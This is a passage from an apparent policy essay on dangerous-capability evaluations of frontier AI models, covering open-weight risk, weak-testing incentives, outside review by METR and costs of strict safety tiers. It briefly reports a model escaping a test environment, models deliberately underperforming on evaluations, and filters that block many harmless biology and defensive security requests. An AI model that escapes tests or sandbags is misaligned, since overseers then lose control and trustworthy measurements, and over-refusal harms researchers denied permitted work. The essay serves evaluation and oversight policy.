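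The difference affects how confident a developer should be before release. Let $q$ be the chance that somebody later finds a way to take the model over the threshold, and $r$ the harm per month once they do. If a developer needs $d$ months to respond with a hosted model, and attackers would go on using released weights for $L$ months, the expected harm is

$$H_{\text{hosted}} = q\,r\,d \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{\text{weights}} = q\,r\,L.$$

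With a response time of one month and weights that remain useful for 24, releasing the weights causes 24 times as much expected harm. If the developer would accept a 10% chance of a late discovery for a hosted model, it should accept only about 0.4% for the same model with public weights. (This assumes that the response stops all further misuse and that nobody steals the hosted model. If better models soon replace the released one, $L$ will be shorter.)

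Before releasing a model's weights, developers should test what attackers could do with the methods they already have and account for methods that may become available later. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible by fine-tuning it is the right kind of test. A wide safety margin can allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet. A developer can also host the model for some months first and invite outsiders to attack it. If they find a serious problem, the developer can still keep the weights private.

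Once the weights are public, it is less clear who should retest a modified version. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%, so an individual can make a model much more dangerous and stay far below the threshold. One advantage of public weights is that independent researchers can retest the model without asking permission, and they may find a problem the developer missed.

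Public weights also affect which models other developers need to protect. Under METR's template, a developer doesn't need robust security for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little. If a better test showed that the developer's model was more capable, this exemption would no longer apply.

### The penalty for testing hard

If tiers depend on measured capability, testing thoroughly can put a developer at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies have identical models with an underlying capability of 70, and each company's stricter tier starts at 60. One company uses a thorough test and measures 64, while the other uses a crude test and measures 52. The first has to pay for stronger security and turn away some users, while the second can sell the same capabilities with fewer restrictions.

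Strict safeguards have a commercial cost. In a reply published by thezvi, Amodei writes that Anthropic's biology filters block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as making sacrifices, but it is plausible that researchers would choose a model that answers their questions. A developer that expects to lose customers in the stricter tier has less reason to look for evidence that its model belongs there.

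This doesn't show that any developer has deliberately tested badly. Weak testing can also come from a tight release schedule or a small evaluation team, and it can harm the developer, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in. But a developer bears the burden of stricter safeguards immediately and may never suffer for missing a capability. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether a company tested badly or made a weaker model.

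Written commitments are a limited guide, because a developer can promise careful elicitation without making clear what it will do with the result. Stelling and colleagues rated some frameworks highly for matching elicitation to realistic attackers, but no company scored above 34% across all 65 criteria, and the median was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored only 54%. Stelling and colleagues also gave seven of the twelve companies a zero for involving internal auditors, so many frameworks don't name anyone inside the company whose job is to check whether the testing was thorough.

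### Common protocols and published effort

One remedy is for all developers to test in the same way. METR's template offers a possible threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if, with proper elicitation, it has a 50% chance of solving offensive tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours. The threshold could mean the same thing at every company only if the companies agreed on the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the token budget.

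In November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations for safety evaluations, which Ryan summarises in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Small choices can also change results, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and how the answer options are ordered. Anthropic recommends that developers document how they set up each test so that others can reproduce it, report the statistical uncertainty, and check automated graders against human experts.

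A fixed protocol would become outdated, especially if it set a token budget too small for newer models, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. It would be safer to treat the protocol as a minimum. Every developer would run the common test, so that models can be compared, and then spend an agreed amount of effort trying to get a higher score from its model by any method. Caputo and colleagues similarly favour more standardisation but want to leave room for better methods.

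Some developers could find even a minimum standard hard to meet safely, since a model may break out of the test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, according to Ryan. A rule that required such tests but not secure places to run them could cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

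Developers could also publish how much effort they put into testing, including the token budget, the number of attempts, the hours of expert work, and whether they removed refusals or fine-tuned the model. The success rate of the same procedure on reference models would be especially useful. Readers could then tell whether a score of 52 came from an afternoon's work or a month's, which would support different conclusions. Developers can disclose these totals without publishing prompts that would help attackers. But even with disclosure, they will still have an incentive to test weakly unless someone treats thinly tested models more cautiously.

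### Can outside evaluators check the work?

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside review depends on the terms of access. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August risk report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, without altering its conclusions. In a heading, thezvi says METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

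That review could assess whether Anthropic's argument followed from the evidence it presented, but couldn't check the evidence independently. METR had somewhat more information when it assessed the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

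METR's evaluators had far greater access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but because of Anthropic's redactions they could publish much less of what they had seen. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, as saying that more access lets reviewers form a clearer picture.

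The access changed what the evaluators believed. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially, and that the prominent researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. After reading the results, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research. She posted this five days before Anthropic said the same in its filing.

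Anthropic has since gone further and placed outside evaluators inside the company. In October, Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security specialists. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought six researchers were far too few, because they would have to keep up with a whole company's internal documents while designing their own tests, and would inevitably leave some things unreviewed. He suggested adding evaluators as models become more capable.

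Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR also lacks independence and authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but companies give it model access and free tokens, which it also uses in its research.

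Social ties make it harder to trust a favourable report, but METR has published conclusions that were inconvenient for Anthropic, including that the company's August report understated the acceleration. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Amodei's proposed law could change this by making access compulsory. Until then, evaluators who find that a developer has tested too weakly can't make it test again.

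### A stricter default for thin testing

Another remedy changes what a weak test is worth. Instead of comparing the score itself with the threshold, the developer adds the most that the test might have missed. If $m$ is the score and $g_{\max}$ the largest plausible elicitation gap, the model qualifies for the lower tier only if

$$m + g_{\max} < T.$$

With the threshold at 60, the two tests from the earlier warning-level example (the thin one might miss 5 to 25 points, the thorough one 3 to 9) would give these results:

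| | Thin test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed for the lower tier | Below 35 | Below 51 |
| Possible scores if underlying capability is 45 | 20–40 | 36–42 |
| Tier for that model | Lower or stricter | Lower |
| Possible scores if underlying capability is 70 | 45–65 | 61–67 |
| Tier for that model | Stricter | Stricter |

The more capable model now ends up in the stricter tier whether its test is thin or thorough, so its developer gains nothing from testing weakly. The developer of the less capable model benefits from a thorough test, which reliably keeps that model in the lower tier. If developers compared raw scores with 60 instead, a thin test would usually put both models in the lower tier.

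The rule works only if somebody other than the developer controls $g_{\max}$. Otherwise a company could run a cursory test and claim that it misses very little. A regulator could set a large default value and let developers reduce it by showing that their methods recover known abilities in reference models. This would still not fully cover a model that deliberately underperforms.

The rule would also be hard on small developers with harmless models, who might not be able to afford thorough tests. It could let them rely on comparisons instead. If a new model is clearly weaker than one that passed a thorough assessment, and its developer isn't offering it with better tools or public weights, the developer has little reason to repeat the work. Amodei's proposed waiting period could help larger developers, who are more often short of time than money. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use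 a much more capable new model for research to improve future models. Mathur reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, which would give testers a little more time before the company starts to depend on the model.

### What too strict a tier costs

A stricter default will put some harmless models in the stricter tier, and much of the burden will fall on their users. For example, OpenAI warned that Astra users could face interruptions in defensive cybersecurity, work that seemed unrelated to security, and long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through the company's programming interface stops.

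Astra met the Critical threshold, so its tier was correct, but its case shows what users would lose if a harmless model were treated the same way. Defenders use much the same skills as attackers to find flaws. If the safeguards stop a defender's work, the flaw may remain open for someone else to exploit, so the tier can increase one risk while reducing another.

False alarms are common even with a good filter, because so few requests are malicious. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about a hundred harmless requests for every malicious one. A developer that wants to catch almost every malicious biology request may accept this, but the people it turns away include those working on vaccines and treatments.

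Delaying a release can also have drawbacks. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners for defensive work until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and made them generally available. He thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead, but that the delay gave many companies time to secure their systems. The same delay would have been wasteful for a model with no unusual ability to attack those systems.

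These losses belong in $K$, the loss from needless safeguards in the earlier rule for choosing a tier. If blocked defensive work and lost research raise $K$ from 1 to 4 while the harm stays at 20, the cut-off rises from 4.8% to 16.7%. A model with an 11.6% chance of being above the threshold would then belong in the lower tier. Caputo and colleagues think decisions should account for the benefits of a release, but warn that nobody can yet measure those benefits well enough to compare them reliably with the risks.

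A developer can often reduce $K$ without moving the model to a lower tier. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced security functions from a small group of testers to defenders in its Daybreak Blue programme, and to adjust the safeguards to cause fewer needless interruptions. Checking who a user is takes effort and excludes some legitimate people, especially independent researchers without a well-known employer. But if most defenders can pass the check, the developer can justify putting a model in the stricter tier on weaker evidence.
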